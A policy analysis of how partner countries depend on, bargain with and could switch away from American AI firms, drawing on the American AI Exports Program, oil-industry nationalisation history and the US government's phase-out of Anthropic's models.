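The alternative is for several countries to build a frontier model together. Leicht told Reed that this might cost about $500 billion over four years, and that each six months of delay would add around $100 billion. The ideal members would be the European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan. They could afford the $125 billion a year, which is about 0.4% of their combined output.

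Leicht nevertheless doubts that it will happen. The estimate is an educated guess, and treasuries would be reluctant to borrow that much for a product with no clear buyers. The project would need about three million of Nvidia's recent Blackwell-class chips. It would also need American coding agents, at least at the start, because the best engineers now rely on them. Washington could withhold both, which would make the members' dependence on the United States unusually dangerous for the first several years. They would have to threaten to withhold things that American firms need in turn, such as the Dutch machines that print advanced chips or South Korean memory.

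The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister, also argues for accepting some dependence. It says a government should decide where in the AI stack it most needs control and rely on partners for the rest. The institute's largest donor is Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, which is OpenAI's partner in Stargate and sells cloud services to governments. Oracle stands to gain if governments take this advice, so the institute's argument is worth comparing with others', including Leicht's, which reaches much the same conclusion.

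### The American AI Exports Program

The programme that carries out Trump's order tries to turn the general case for American AI into something that a foreign government can buy. From 1 April to 30 June 2026, groups of companies could apply to have their package added to an official menu. Each consortium had to cover five layers:

1. hardware and related infrastructure, including chips and cloud services;
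2. data pipelines and labelling;
3. AI models;
4. security;
5. applications for particular uses, such as education or government administration.

A consortium needs an "anchor member", an American company that files the proposal and deals with the department. Normally at least 51% of the hardware's value must be American, and Americans must own at least 51% of the company behind the model. Companies from countries of concern cannot join. In special cases, a foreign firm may provide the models or most of the hardware layer, but only in a package for its own country, so a government could in principle buy an American package built around a domestic model if Washington decided that this served the American national interest.

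The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) counted 78 applications. The department named the first 33 consortia on 16 November, and by then was calling the scheme the American SI Exports Program. According to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026), American commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers, and a second phase, open since 30 November, lets companies apply for support for a single deal without offering the full stack.

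The chosen consortia get introductions to foreign officials, faster review of their export licences and priority referrals to federal lenders. But the International Trade Administration states that selection does not guarantee a licence, financing or a foreign buyer.

OpenAI calls itself an "anchor partner" of the programme, which probably means that it leads a consortium, and says that the programme supports its partnership with Chile. A consortium must be able to supply all five layers, but a customer may take only some of them, so the programme can support an agreement without chips or a data centre.

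Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the program could become a way to approve deals that the industry would have pursued anyway. If so, it would give partner countries little new access. It could help more where a project can't go ahead without a federal loan or a chip licence.

American think tanks have also pressed the department to take foreign worries about dependence seriously. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) notes that delegates from over 100 countries adopted a declaration in February that defined AI sovereignty as "complete independence" from foreign technology platforms. It warns that such countries may turn to other suppliers if the programme offers them nothing acceptable. The Institute for Progress recommends data centres inside the buyer's country and confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted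 in memory so that the cloud operator cannot read it. It also suggests that exports include the means for a country to test the models itself. Testing would do the most to help a government restrain a firm, since a ministry that can find a model's faults has less need to rely on the supplier's claims.

Another supporter, the think tank America First Policy Institute, lists "dissuading burdensome foreign regulation" among the ways diplomats might help the industry in *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*. The official call for proposals does not mention this. But if American diplomats did both promote AI exports and discourage regulation, partner countries would have to give up some of their freedom to regulate in return for access. A dispute between Chile and OpenAI, for example, would also involve an export that the American government was promoting, which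 would make American retaliation more likely.

### Whether access is worth having if someone can withdraw it

Critics reply that access is worth little if a foreign company or government can take it away. This became a practical concern in June 2026, when the US government suspended foreign access to Anthropic's models for two weeks.

Leicht answers by separating the dangers, because the remedies differ and some are cheap. If a supplier raises its prices or withholds its best model, a country needs other suppliers to turn to, so it should avoid data-centre contracts that tie it to one developer and build its software so that it can swap models. If suppliers run short of computing power and serve their own market first, contracts with several providers in different places help. But a country cannot stockpile AI as it stockpiles oil, so it cannot remove the danger of a shortage.

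A complete cut-off is the hardest to prepare for. Leicht calls it a "nuclear option" that would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. A government can still protect its most sensitive work by running it in secure domestic data centres, under contracts that allow this. It can also help keep a developer such as Mistral in business as a fallback for a group of allies. Leicht thinks running the whole economy on such a fallback in normal times would be ruinously expensive.

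Access can also get worse without being cut off. Three days after naming the 33 consortia, the Department of Commerce published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The department says these countries present a higher risk of chips being diverted. Two of them, Singapore and Malaysia, are partners of OpenAI. Chips for companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the companies report on them, so the rule limits what these countries can own more than what American firms can run there. A Singaporean company that wants its own cluster now needs US government approval, though a ministry that uses ChatGPT may see no change.

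Still, a foreign model can be worth using even if access to it might be cut off. Suppose that a model saves a tax office $200 million a year, and that losing it overnight would cost $1 billion. The model is then worth using as long as the chance of a cut-off in any year is below 20%. If the office keeps a fallback that halves the damage and costs little, that threshold rises to 40%. This supports Leicht's advice for most public services, but much less so for air defence or a hospital's emergency ward, where the damage from a sudden loss could be far greater than anything the model had saved.

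The suspension seems to have made Leicht himself less comfortable with relying on imports. In the interview with Reed, after the suspension had begun, he called every strategy short of building a frontier model a bet, for instance that cheaper developers will keep up or that Washington will be less volatile than some people fear. He thinks a country can probably place enough of these bets to end up fine, but that only building its own model would make that certain.

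In the tax office's calculation, the chance of a cut-off also doesn't depend on how the government behaves. But if a government expects that restraining the firm would make a cut-off more likely, it can protect its $200 million a year by leaving the firm alone. The access is then well worth having, and it gives the government a reason not to speak out against the firm.

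## The case that partner governments gain leverage over the firm

A government has less reason to keep quiet if the firm also needs the country. People who think the deals strengthen governments point out that a firm with much of its computing abroad relies on a foreign state for electricity, land and permits, and that the state can ask for something in return. According to the Middle East Institute (2026), Gulf governments expect to gain new economic leverage by supplying both energy and computing power. They have some grounds for this, since firms that want to build in the United States face slow permits and crowded grids, while Saudi Arabia and the UAE have plenty of cheap energy. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* reports that data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and that this share may triple by 2028.

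### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

The theory behind this view is the obsolescing bargain, which comes from the Harvard economist Raymond Vernon's book about American multinationals, *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). According to Eden's *The realist adjusts the sails* (2000), Vernon introduced the idea to explain what happens in natural resource industries.

Before an oil or mining company invests, it can choose among several countries and has skills that the host lacks, so the host offers generous terms. Once the company has drilled a well or dug a mine, it can't take it away. If profits turn out higher than expected, the host starts to resent seeing them go abroad. By then, some of its own people may have learned the trade. The government asks for more, starting with higher taxes and sometimes going as far as taking over the whole business. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining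 Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes the company's assets as turning into hostages.

Suppose a mine costs $1 billion to build and will earn $200 million a year, after running costs, for ten years. Ignoring interest, the company must keep $100 million a year to get its money back, so before building it will agree to at most $100 million a year in tax. Once the mine is built, the company would recover nothing by leaving, so the host government can raise the tax to almost $200 million a year and the company will still do better to stay.

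A company that foresees this leverage will try to protect itself before it builds, perhaps through an investment treaty or by giving the government a share of the profits. The leverage view and the co-optation view are therefore largely compatible here, because the more pressure a host government could put on a firm, the more reason the firm has to make that government a stakeholder.

### How oil-producing countries raised their terms

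Saudi Arabia took nearly half a century to go from hosting a foreign oil company to owning it. Aramco's *Our history* begins in 1933, when Standard Oil of California signed a concession giving it the right to find and sell oil in the kingdom. Its local company, later renamed Aramco, struck oil in commercial quantities in 1938. At the end of 1950, Aramco agreed to split its profits equally with the king. Time put the king's share for that year at $90 million, compared with $60 million under the old royalty of 34 cents a barrel. The agreement delighted other Middle Eastern producers and dismayed Britain, which was then bargaining hard with Iran.

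Iran went further and nationalised its oil in March 1951. Western companies boycotted the oil, and in 1953 the United States and Britain helped overthrow the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh. The next year a new agreement gave Western companies half of Iran's production. The harm from retaliation by the firm's home state, which is H in the model of the co-optation case, turned out to be enormous.

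Oil-producing countries did better when they acted together, though not at first. Five of them founded the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) in 1960, yet the major companies' share of output outside North America and the Communist countries rose from 72% to 76% by 1966, according to Journey to Forever's *The Seven Sisters*. This changed in 1970, when Libya raised its tax rate on the companies from 50% to 55%. Iran and Kuwait followed, OPEC made 55% the minimum, and the companies gave in in February 1971.

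Governments then asked for ownership. Oil & Gas Journal's *International Petroleum Agreements* describes an October 1972 agreement under which host states were to take 25% of the concessions in 1973 and work up to 51% by 1982. Most did not wait that long, because oil rose from less than $3 a barrel in 1973 to $10 in 1975. Saudi Arabia bought 25% of Aramco in 1973, raised its share to 60% the next year and owned all of it by 1980. Kuwait and Qatar took full ownership in 1975, and Venezuela in 1976. The UAE stopped at 60% and kept the foreign companies as partners, which may be the closest precedent for its current approach to AI.

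Between 1970 and 1981, the share of world oil production owned by international companies fell from 94% to 41%, and the share owned by the seven largest fell from 61% to 22%, according to MERIP (1984), a magazine of research on the Middle East.

But the companies kept more than this suggests. Many had the right to buy back oil from the states that had taken it over. Counting those purchases, the seven largest still controlled 37% of non-communist production in 1982. OPEC countries had less than 8% of the non-communist world's refining capacity. When the companies thought Nigeria's price too high that year, they took most of their oil from elsewhere. The five biggest American companies earned $9.1 billion in 1982, up from $3.8 billion ten years before, an increase that roughly matched inflation.

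Host governments also lost leverage when oil became plentiful. The price fell to about $8 a barrel in 1986, and governments began to compete for investors. Britain cut its share of the marginal profit from its fields from more than 90% in 1982 to 30% for fields developed after 1993. After 2000, prices rose and host governments demanded more. If computing follows the same pattern, a country with spare electricity has leverage while electricity is scarce elsewhere, but will lose much of that leverage if American states start approving power lines faster.

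### What the oil history suggests about "sovereign" AI

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* is gloomier about the same history, arguing that a state can own an industry without being able to run it. Foreign companies taught local workers mainly to operate particular machines and kept most engineering and research elsewhere, so producing countries still needed foreign expertise after nationalisation. Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela hired their former concessionaires to provide technical services, according to Oil & Gas Journal.

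The training that comes with AI deals carries a similar risk, according to the paper. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India, but partly on its own tools. One of these, the NeMo toolkit, is open source, but using it in a working product requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per chip per year. At that price, licences for a cluster of 10,000 chips would cost $45 million a year. The paper recommends that governments measure how much of their people's training would be useful with another supplier. Saudi Aramco did something comparable after nationalisation, when it began to score its suppliers on local salaries, training and research.

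A larger concern in the paper is that sellers get to define sovereignty. Nvidia defines sovereign AI as a nation's capacity to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. A government could meet that definition by filling a data center with Nvidia's chips. Cloud companies stress that data stays inside the country, although American law can still oblige them to hand it over. Oil companies similarly used names and numbers to obscure the question of control. The Iraq Petroleum Company's main connection to Iraq was the location of the oil. In Iran, the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company responded to disputes over who should control the oil with elaborate royalty formulas, which shifted the argument to how much the company should pay.

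A government that adopts the seller's idea of sovereignty may use its leverage to bargain for the wrong thing. It might insist on local data storage but forget to ask for the right to inspect the model, or to keep running it during a dispute.

### Where the comparison with oil breaks down

Oil companies went abroad to extract oil, whereas AI firms mostly go abroad to sell their services. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* acknowledges this difference but adds that the sales pitch can hide what a firm extracts. How well the oil analogy holds probably depends on the type of deal. A campus that uses Emirati electricity to answer requests from other countries is much like an oil concession. The analogy doesn't fit a chatbot for Estonian schools, which gives Estonia nothing comparable to a mine to use as leverage.

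Vernon's argument depends on the foreign firm having sunk its own money in the host country, but a local company may have paid for the campus instead. If OpenAI left its planned campus in Sydney, the Australian developer NEXTDC would be stuck with the building. A host has a stronger position where American companies pay for the buildings and chips themselves, as they may in some of the Qatari data centres they are to operate.

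Location also matters less for AI than for oil. Oil companies have to drill where the oil is, but an AI firm can put a data centre almost anywhere with power and a good network connection. Countries therefore compete to attract data centres, partly by promising firms few obstacles. CSIS counts accommodating regulation among the Gulf's attractions, alongside cheap energy. A government that won a campus partly by promising light rules would make itself less attractive to firms if it tightened them.

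Research on technology's role in Vernon's idea is fairly discouraging for hosts. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Bargaining power explained the terms they got, but Kobrin did not find the steady shift towards the host that others had seen in oil and copper. Kobrin concluded that where technology keeps changing, the bargain becomes obsolete very slowly, and the firm may even gain power. Vernon had made a similar qualification, and it applies even to oil, where companies regained some influence when drilling moved into deep water and became more difficult.

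Mexico's car industry shows how this can happen. According to research summarised by Eden and colleagues, the Mexican government was strongest before the foreign carmakers came in, because they wanted access to its market. The carmakers' position improved once they had built ties with local suppliers and dealers and could promise more new technology. AI firms release new models every few months, so they seem more like the carmakers than like copper mine owners.

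### A seized data centre after one, three and five years

A state that takes over a data centre gets a building, a power connection and a large number of chips that are losing value. Taking over an oil field is different, because oil from an old field sells for about as much as oil from a new one. The example below uses assumed rates, chosen for illustration, to estimate how much usable capacity the state would keep.

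- The host starts with 100,000 working chips.
- It cannot import spare parts, so each year it loses 10% of the chips it has left, to faults in the chips themselves or in the cooling and networking around them.
- Chips on sale elsewhere do 40% more work per unit of electricity every year.
- The firm withdraws its models at once, and the host switches to open-weight ones.
- Nobody can disable the chips from abroad.

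After *t* years, the host has 0.9^t of its original capacity, while a new campus with the same power supply could do 1.4^t times as much as the original.

| Years without the supplier | Chips still working | Share of original capacity | Compared with a new campus on the same power supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90,000 | 90% | 64% |
| 3 | 72,900 | 73% | 27% |
| 5 | 59,000 | 59% | 11% |

Breakdowns account for the smaller part of the decline in the last column. Even if no chip ever failed, a five-year-old campus would do only 19% as much as a new one. Saudi Arabia got its first share in Aramco forty years after granting the concession, and the oil was still valuable. A government that seized these chips after only five years would get something close to scrap, unless the firm had kept replacing them.

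The host would still have nearly 60,000 chips, which could probably serve the ministries, schools and hospitals of a small country for years. If open-weight models became more efficient, the chips might do more for the public in year five than in year one. But the service would depend on models published by others, and the strongest of these are mostly Chinese. From the first day, the host would have no capacity for work that needed the firm's own frontier model. And if the last assumption is wrong and the supplier can switch the chips off, the host would be left with a building and an electricity connection but no working chips.

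So seizure is a weak threat, except perhaps from a government that mainly wants to keep basic services running during a dispute. Even that government would need skilled operators, and Al Majalla's *The AI alliance rewriting Washington’s Gulf strategy* lists the companies that can run such systems among the components the United States holds.

### What a host still controls

A government can put pressure on a firm without seizing its assets, for instance by raising the price of electricity or delaying the permit for the next phase. If a public body or state fund owns shares, it may also have a say in how the firm or the campus operates. Because chips have a short life, the firm has to refit the campus every few years and often wants to expand it at the same time, which gives the government repeated chances to set conditions. For example, it could require outside testing of new models before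 approving the next power connection.

In the model from the co-optation case, this kind of control raises p, the government's chance of success. In that example, the government would not have held back if p had been a little more than five percentage points higher.

Whether hosting a campus adds that much depends on how the firm sees the threat. Suppose testing would cost the firm $400 million in delayed sales, and losing the next phase of the campus would cost it $1 billion. The firm should give way if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the government would refuse the permit. But a refusal would also hurt the host's construction companies, its expected revenue and the value of any shares it owned. The firm knows this, so a large stake also lowers p by making the government's threats less believable.

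A firm can also ask its home government for help. In the 1980s Canada, a rich country with plenty of its own oil, tried to change the terms for foreign oil companies under its National Energy Program. Eden and colleagues report that the companies defeated the attempt by enlisting the American government, moving rigs out of Canada and cancelling investments. An AI firm could do all of these things, although a finished data center campus would be harder to move than a rig.

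I expect a host government to have the most leverage when the firm has spent heavily on a site, needs more power soon and has no other site ready. The government could then use that leverage for modest demands, such as access for testers, better prices or a share of the computing time. Giving up a profitable model, however, would cost the firm much more than losing one campus.

### Pooling bottlenecks, and the separate deals that could prevent it

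OPEC's members got further together than most of them had alone, and several writers want something similar for AI. In a reply to Leicht's estimate that an independent frontier model would cost $500 billion, guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, proposes that middle powers first pool the bottlenecks they already control. The list, which guywj takes from an article by Judith Dada in The Economist, includes:

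- the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips;
- high-bandwidth memory from South Korea;
- chipmaking equipment from Japan;
- energy from Canada and Norway;
- industrial data from Germany;
- security expertise and research talent from Britain.

guywj concedes that ASML alone has given Europe almost no leverage. It has mostly invited American pressure, since Washington can retaliate in defence, finance and trade. The hope is that a group could withstand pressure that a single country cannot. If the group collapsed, its members would at least have found this out before spending $500 billion.

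Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes pooling purchases. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works, compared with the €10 billion in public money on offer for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories". Under the proposal, Europe, Japan and South Korea would commit a fixed share of their spending in areas such as telecommunications and critical infrastructure, and open these contracts to one another's suppliers. The proposal rejects using chipmaking equipment or memory to apply pressure, because this would provoke the confrontation that the group should avoid. That seems prudent, but it gives up the group's strongest sources of leverage.

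One objection to both plans is that the United States, or a firm, can offer each member a separate deal. guywj accepts that this could break the coalition and replies only that a joint frontier model would have the same weakness. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based on a June 2026 workshop, suggests that Washington might see an independent group as a security problem and use bilateral deals to stop it from forming.

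Something like this may already be happening. Japan and South Korea joined the American-led Pax Silica early, and the EU joined in late June 2026 after initial objections from France. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter, which Brookings also discusses. According to the draft, a country cannot take part in both Pax Silica and "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover a club of middle powers. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter.

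Brookings proposes holding its group together by tying benefits to contributions. A country that stopped contributing would lose subsidised computing power, shared models and access to the other members' public contracts. Members could still sign with American or Chinese firms as long as they did not divert shared assets or weaken the group's security. This would give members more to lose by leaving, though a government might still leave if Washington offered it enough chips.

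The oil history gives one reason for more optimism about separate deals. Saudi Arabia won a half share in 1950 and Libya won a 55% tax in 1970, each on its own, and other producers could then demand the same because they knew the terms. AI agreements are often vaguer and less public; Chileans learned the details of their government's three-page memorandum from a newspaper. If partner governments published what they had obtained on price, testing and access, each could ask for the best terms any of them had won, without needing a treaty or Washington's approval.

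However, pooling would not necessarily make governments a stronger check on AI firms, since guywj mainly wants to use the leverage to secure access to American frontier models. The Stanford memo warns that a country may be able to use a bottleneck only once before its customers find other suppliers. A government that used its one threat to get access to a model would need another way to insist on having it tested.

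## How hard it is for a partner country to change supplier

A government may have leverage over an AI firm and still not use it, because a dispute could shut down the government's own services. In the model from the co-optation case, D stands for this harm, which is the service the country loses plus the cost of replacing the supplier. D varies a lot between layers of the AI stack. A ministry can sometimes change the model behind a chatbot in days, but changing the data centre, the chips or the way its staff work takes much longer.

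### What each side controls, layer by layer

When a partner country hosts a data centre and runs a firm's models in it, control usually divides roughly like this:

| Layer | Usually under local control | Usually still with foreign suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Where stored files and conversations sit | Logins, billing and other account data |
| Data centre | Land, power, often the building | Cloud software, sometimes daily operation |
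| Chips | Ownership, in some deals | Design, replacements and the software that runs on them |
| Model weights (the model's parameters) | Nothing | Everything |
| Updates | At most, whether to use a new feature | Which models become available locally, and when |
| Applications | The rules, the forms and the final decision | Often the tools that connect them to the model |
| Staff skills | The staff | Much of the training |

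Countries have made the most progress on where their data is stored. According to OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe*, the firm first let customers store their content in Europe, and by October 2025 had added nine countries, including the UAE, Japan and Britain. This helps a ministry comply with data-protection law, but it hardly lowers D, because a ministry can lose a service even if all its files are stored in its own country.

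Strict location rules can make an outage worse. HFS Research, a consultancy, cites Amazon's data centres in Bahrain, where a strike hit in March 2026. Some customers could not move their work elsewhere because their rules tied it to that location.

A government AI service often depends on several suppliers, each building on another's product. In Germany, OpenAI planned to offer its models to public agencies through Delos Cloud, a German service that runs on Microsoft's Azure. An agency there could probably drop OpenAI and keep Delos. Dropping Microsoft would be much harder, because the rest of the service runs on Azure.

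The firms also provide some of the AI training in partner countries. OpenAI's national programme for Australia included training for Australians as well as a planned data centre (OpenAI, 2025). A civil servant who learns to write good instructions for one chatbot can use most of that skill with another, but will have to learn the new one's menus, shortcuts and typical mistakes.

### Local inference

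Local inference means running the model on chips in the customer's own country or region. By late November 2026, OpenAI offered it for ChatGPT in Europe, the United States and the UAE. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* sets out the terms.

Suppose an official in Abu Dhabi uploads a permit application and asks whether it is complete. OpenAI's systems first check the official's login and route the request, possibly outside the UAE. If the application is a PDF, they may also extract its text abroad. The most sensitive step, running the model on that text to produce an answer, then takes place in a UAE data centre. OpenAI also stores the conversation in the country.

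Running OpenAI's model on chips inside the country protects data, because fewer copies leave the country and foreigners have fewer chances to see it. But the ministry using the model gets no control of it, since it cannot copy, inspect or change the weights. If OpenAI stopped accepting the ministry's logins, the ministry would lose the service even though the chips were still in the country.

OpenAI also decides how quickly local customers get new models. At one point it offered only GPT-5.2 for local inference in the UAE. By October 2026 it offered GPT-5.5 and one version of GPT-5.6, and by late November the whole GPT-5.6 family, although GPT-6.2 was already out. Emirati customers who insist on local inference also go without some features, such as workspace agents, which carry out tasks for a team. The UAE hosts the programme's first Stargate campus abroad, so smaller partners are unlikely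 to get better terms.

### CNAS's count of sovereign AI projects

Governments have responded to this kind of dependence by building more of the AI stack themselves, usually with foreign help. The *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), counts these projects outside the United States and China. It includes a project only if there is a public document, such as a law, contract or memorandum, and the government contributes resources such as money, land or computing time. The government must also have said it wants domestic AI capacity for security, economic or cultural reasons. If the budget is public, the state must contribute at least $2 million for infrastructure, or $250,000 for a model or dataset. Otherwise, CNAS staff judge the project's scale from evidence such as the number of chips.

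The CNAS index leaves out contracts that mainly buy ready-made AI services, which excludes most school licences for ChatGPT and probably Chile's memorandum. It therefore covers what countries build but omits many of the services they buy, for which they depend on suppliers most.

CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that the index had reached 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* reports that more than three fifths of the projects disclose a foreign partner and that four fifths of those have an American one, so about half of all the projects involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects.

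The money is much more concentrated in a few countries than the projects are. Ten countries account for about 90% of disclosed investment, and the UAE and Japan alone for nearly two thirds. These totals mix early announcements with money governments have already spent, so the real shares may differ in a few years.

The share of projects in the CNAS index with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31% at its release in April 2026 to 37%, because about half of the projects added since January have none. At first, this seems to point towards independence. Ten low- and middle-income countries, including Ghana, Nepal and Paraguay, joined the index in the first half of the year. The Asia-Pacific region added 16 projects and Europe added 13.

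Projects with "no disclosed foreign partner" may often simply not have ordered their chips yet. CNAS counts a chip maker as a partner if the project depends on its hardware, so it can't count one until the supplier is known. One entry, a planned $97 million Spanish supercomputer for health research, lists only Spanish and EU partners and does not specify its chips. Infrastructure made up 80% of new projects in the first half of 2026, up from 62% in the previous six months, and some of these infrastructure projects will presumably gain an American partner when they buy hardware. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any sovereign computing project outside China doing without American technology in the near term.

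### Stanford's survey of what firms sell

*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) compares the main sovereignty programmes of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and OpenAI, and reviews a looser selection of smaller companies. It reports Nvidia "AI factories" (ready-made data centres for AI) in 25 countries and 18 initiatives under OpenAI for Countries as of June 2026.

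The survey is most useful on cloud services, which it divides by who runs them:

1. The American company runs the cloud and adds technical controls. Microsoft, for example, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud, so that they can make their data unreadable to Microsoft.
2. A local company runs the cloud on American technology. In France, S3NS, which the defence group Thales controls, does this with Google's.
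3. Local staff run a system with no connection to the American company's network, and in some cases none to the internet. The buyers are mostly defence and intelligence agencies.

A customer that moves down this list pays more and gets more protection. Only the last arrangement should keep working for long if the supplier cuts the connection, though Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts that all such systems are as isolated as their sellers suggest.

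One paper concludes that the big companies' offers often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence". A government that buys an Nvidia AI factory no longer has to rent from an American cloud company, but switching from Nvidia to a rival such as AMD could require rewriting a lot of code. OpenAI gives countries local access to a strong model but no way to inspect or modify it. Smaller sellers also depend on other companies for hardware. Sovereign Australia AI, which wants to build an Australian model for Australian users, relies on Nvidia's chips.

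This judgement is about products and is based on press releases, company blogs and news reports. Meinhardt and colleagues did not examine contracts or measure what it cost any customer to leave, so their survey is better at showing where dependence exists than how large it is. Stanford HAI, which published the survey, has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and James Landay, one of the four authors, is a consultant to Google. The conclusion is unflattering to these donors, but they will not mind the advice that governments should accept some dependence.

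In Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), Landay says that changing the cloud provider behind a country's AI is like changing cable companies, but far harder. That is probably true of a whole national system, but most disputes would start with something smaller, such as one service in one ministry.

### Moving a permit-checking service to another model

Suppose a ministry uses a model to check permit applications, much as Abu Dhabi's pilot does. It has 150 officials and receives 24,000 applications a month. Each application takes an official one hour with the model and two hours without it. The ministry pays the supplier $150,000 a month. The figures in this example are invented.

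Before it can switch, the ministry has to check whether the new model applies the rules correctly. It runs 5,000 old applications through both models, and they disagree on 500. Two experts each spend an hour on every disagreement, then adjust the new model's instructions. Three rounds take 3,000 hours of expert time, which costs $120,000 at $40 an hour.

Five engineers, each paid $15,000 a month, spend four months connecting the new model to the ministry's forms, records and login system. The ministry keeps the old service running during those months, so it pays two suppliers at once. Every official takes two days of training and then works 10% more slowly for two months.

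If the old service ends suddenly, the ministry avoids paying for two services at once. But for four months its officials process only half the applications, leaving a backlog of 48,000. Each of these then takes an hour of overtime to clear, at $60 an hour.

| Invented figures, $ thousand | Planned move | Sudden loss |
|---|---|---|
| Retesting | 120 | 120 |
| Integration | 300 | 300 |
| Training | 96 | 96 |
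| Slower work at first | 192 | 192 |
| Overlap of contracts | 600 | 0 |
| Clearing the backlog | 0 | 2,880 |
| Total | 1,308 | 3,588 |

A planned move costs a little under nine months of the supplier's fees, which a ministry can afford. Losing the supplier suddenly costs nearly three times as much, not counting the harm to people who waited months for a permit.

In the model from the co-optation case, D was $130 million after the deal, and the government did not restrain the firm. Suddenly losing 36 services like this one would cost $129 million, but replacing them in an orderly way would cost only $47 million. If D were $47 million, restraining the firm would cost $267 million in total, less than the expected gain of $300 million, and the government would act. A few months' notice could therefore determine whether a government restrains a firm.

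Some features of this example make switching easier. Officials still make every decision, so a mistake by the new model wastes time but rarely does direct harm. An AI agent that issues permits itself would need much more testing. The ministry also owns its rulebook in a form that any model can read. If the old supplier had converted 2,000 rules into a format that only the supplier's tools could use, the ministry would have to convert them again. At five hours a rule, that would add $400,000, more than the engineers cost.

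### What happened when American agencies dropped Claude

In 2026 the US government switched away from Anthropic. The company wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and declared the firm a supply-chain risk, and in late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out its products within six months.

Some agencies switched almost at once. By the following Monday, the State Department had told staff that its internal chatbot would use OpenAI's GPT-4.1 "for now", according to a Reuters report published by Daily Sabah as *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute*. The department kept its chatbot, but with a model that The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* called outdated.

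Other agencies had more to lose. An employee of the Food and Drug Administration told NOTUS that the agency had spent a year training its reviewers to write prompts, and that the decision would "wipe out 18 months of efforts". This is one unhappy person's estimate, made just after the order, and some of what the reviewers learned about writing prompts for Claude surely applies to ChatGPT. NASA had two chatbots that used Claude, and FedScoop reported that it was unclear whether either had another model available.

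The Pentagon took the longest, finishing around the start of October, some eight months after the order. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that in March the department's chief digital officer said it would need more than a month just to begin replacing the Anthropic tools in use in operations in Iran. In September, Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, said the move was about 90% complete, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The department missed its target of the end of August because Claude was built into several systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news report that cites the BBC.

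Michael said that the change had "been great" and that soldiers liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better. He has an incentive to say so, because the department is fighting Anthropic in court. But the Pentagon now uses several models, and he also said that relying on a single one had been a mistake, apart from the dispute.

If the Pentagon, one of the world's most demanding customers, can replace a model in about eight months during a war, a foreign education ministry should be able to replace one too, though it would lack some of the Pentagon's advantages. The Pentagon could choose among several leading firms subject to US law. It also told Anthropic to keep serving it for up to six months to smooth the transition, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). A partner government in a dispute with OpenAI would have to ask for such a period unless its contract already granted one.

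### Open-weight models as a fallback

Leading models are now similar enough that many customers treat them as interchangeable, which is why the State Department could swap one for another over a weekend. A government that distrusts all the big firms can also fall back on an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw.

A partner country that switched from a closed model to an open-weight one would give up less quality than one might expect. The research group Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a wider gap for some tasks, including six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven for a visual reasoning test that involves assembling IKEA furniture. Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar gap of four to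 seven months in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

A four-month delay hardly matters for permit checking, and an Emirati ministry that insists on local inference already uses a model other than OpenAI's latest. A seven-month delay could matter a great deal to an agency that defends a power grid against attackers with newer tools.

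Partner governments and their companies know that open models are an option. Kiril Evtimov, the chief technology officer of G42, told a conference in 2025 that countries might use them for things like government services when other approaches cost too much (Fortune, 2025). That September, a few months after the announcement of Stargate UAE, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released a reasoning model, K2-Think. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) reports that they built it on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The UAE gave up Chinese hardware to please Washington but has kept some access to Chinese models. OpenAI also supplies a fallback. Its *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) announced that the company's open-weight models would be part of OpenAI for Countries.

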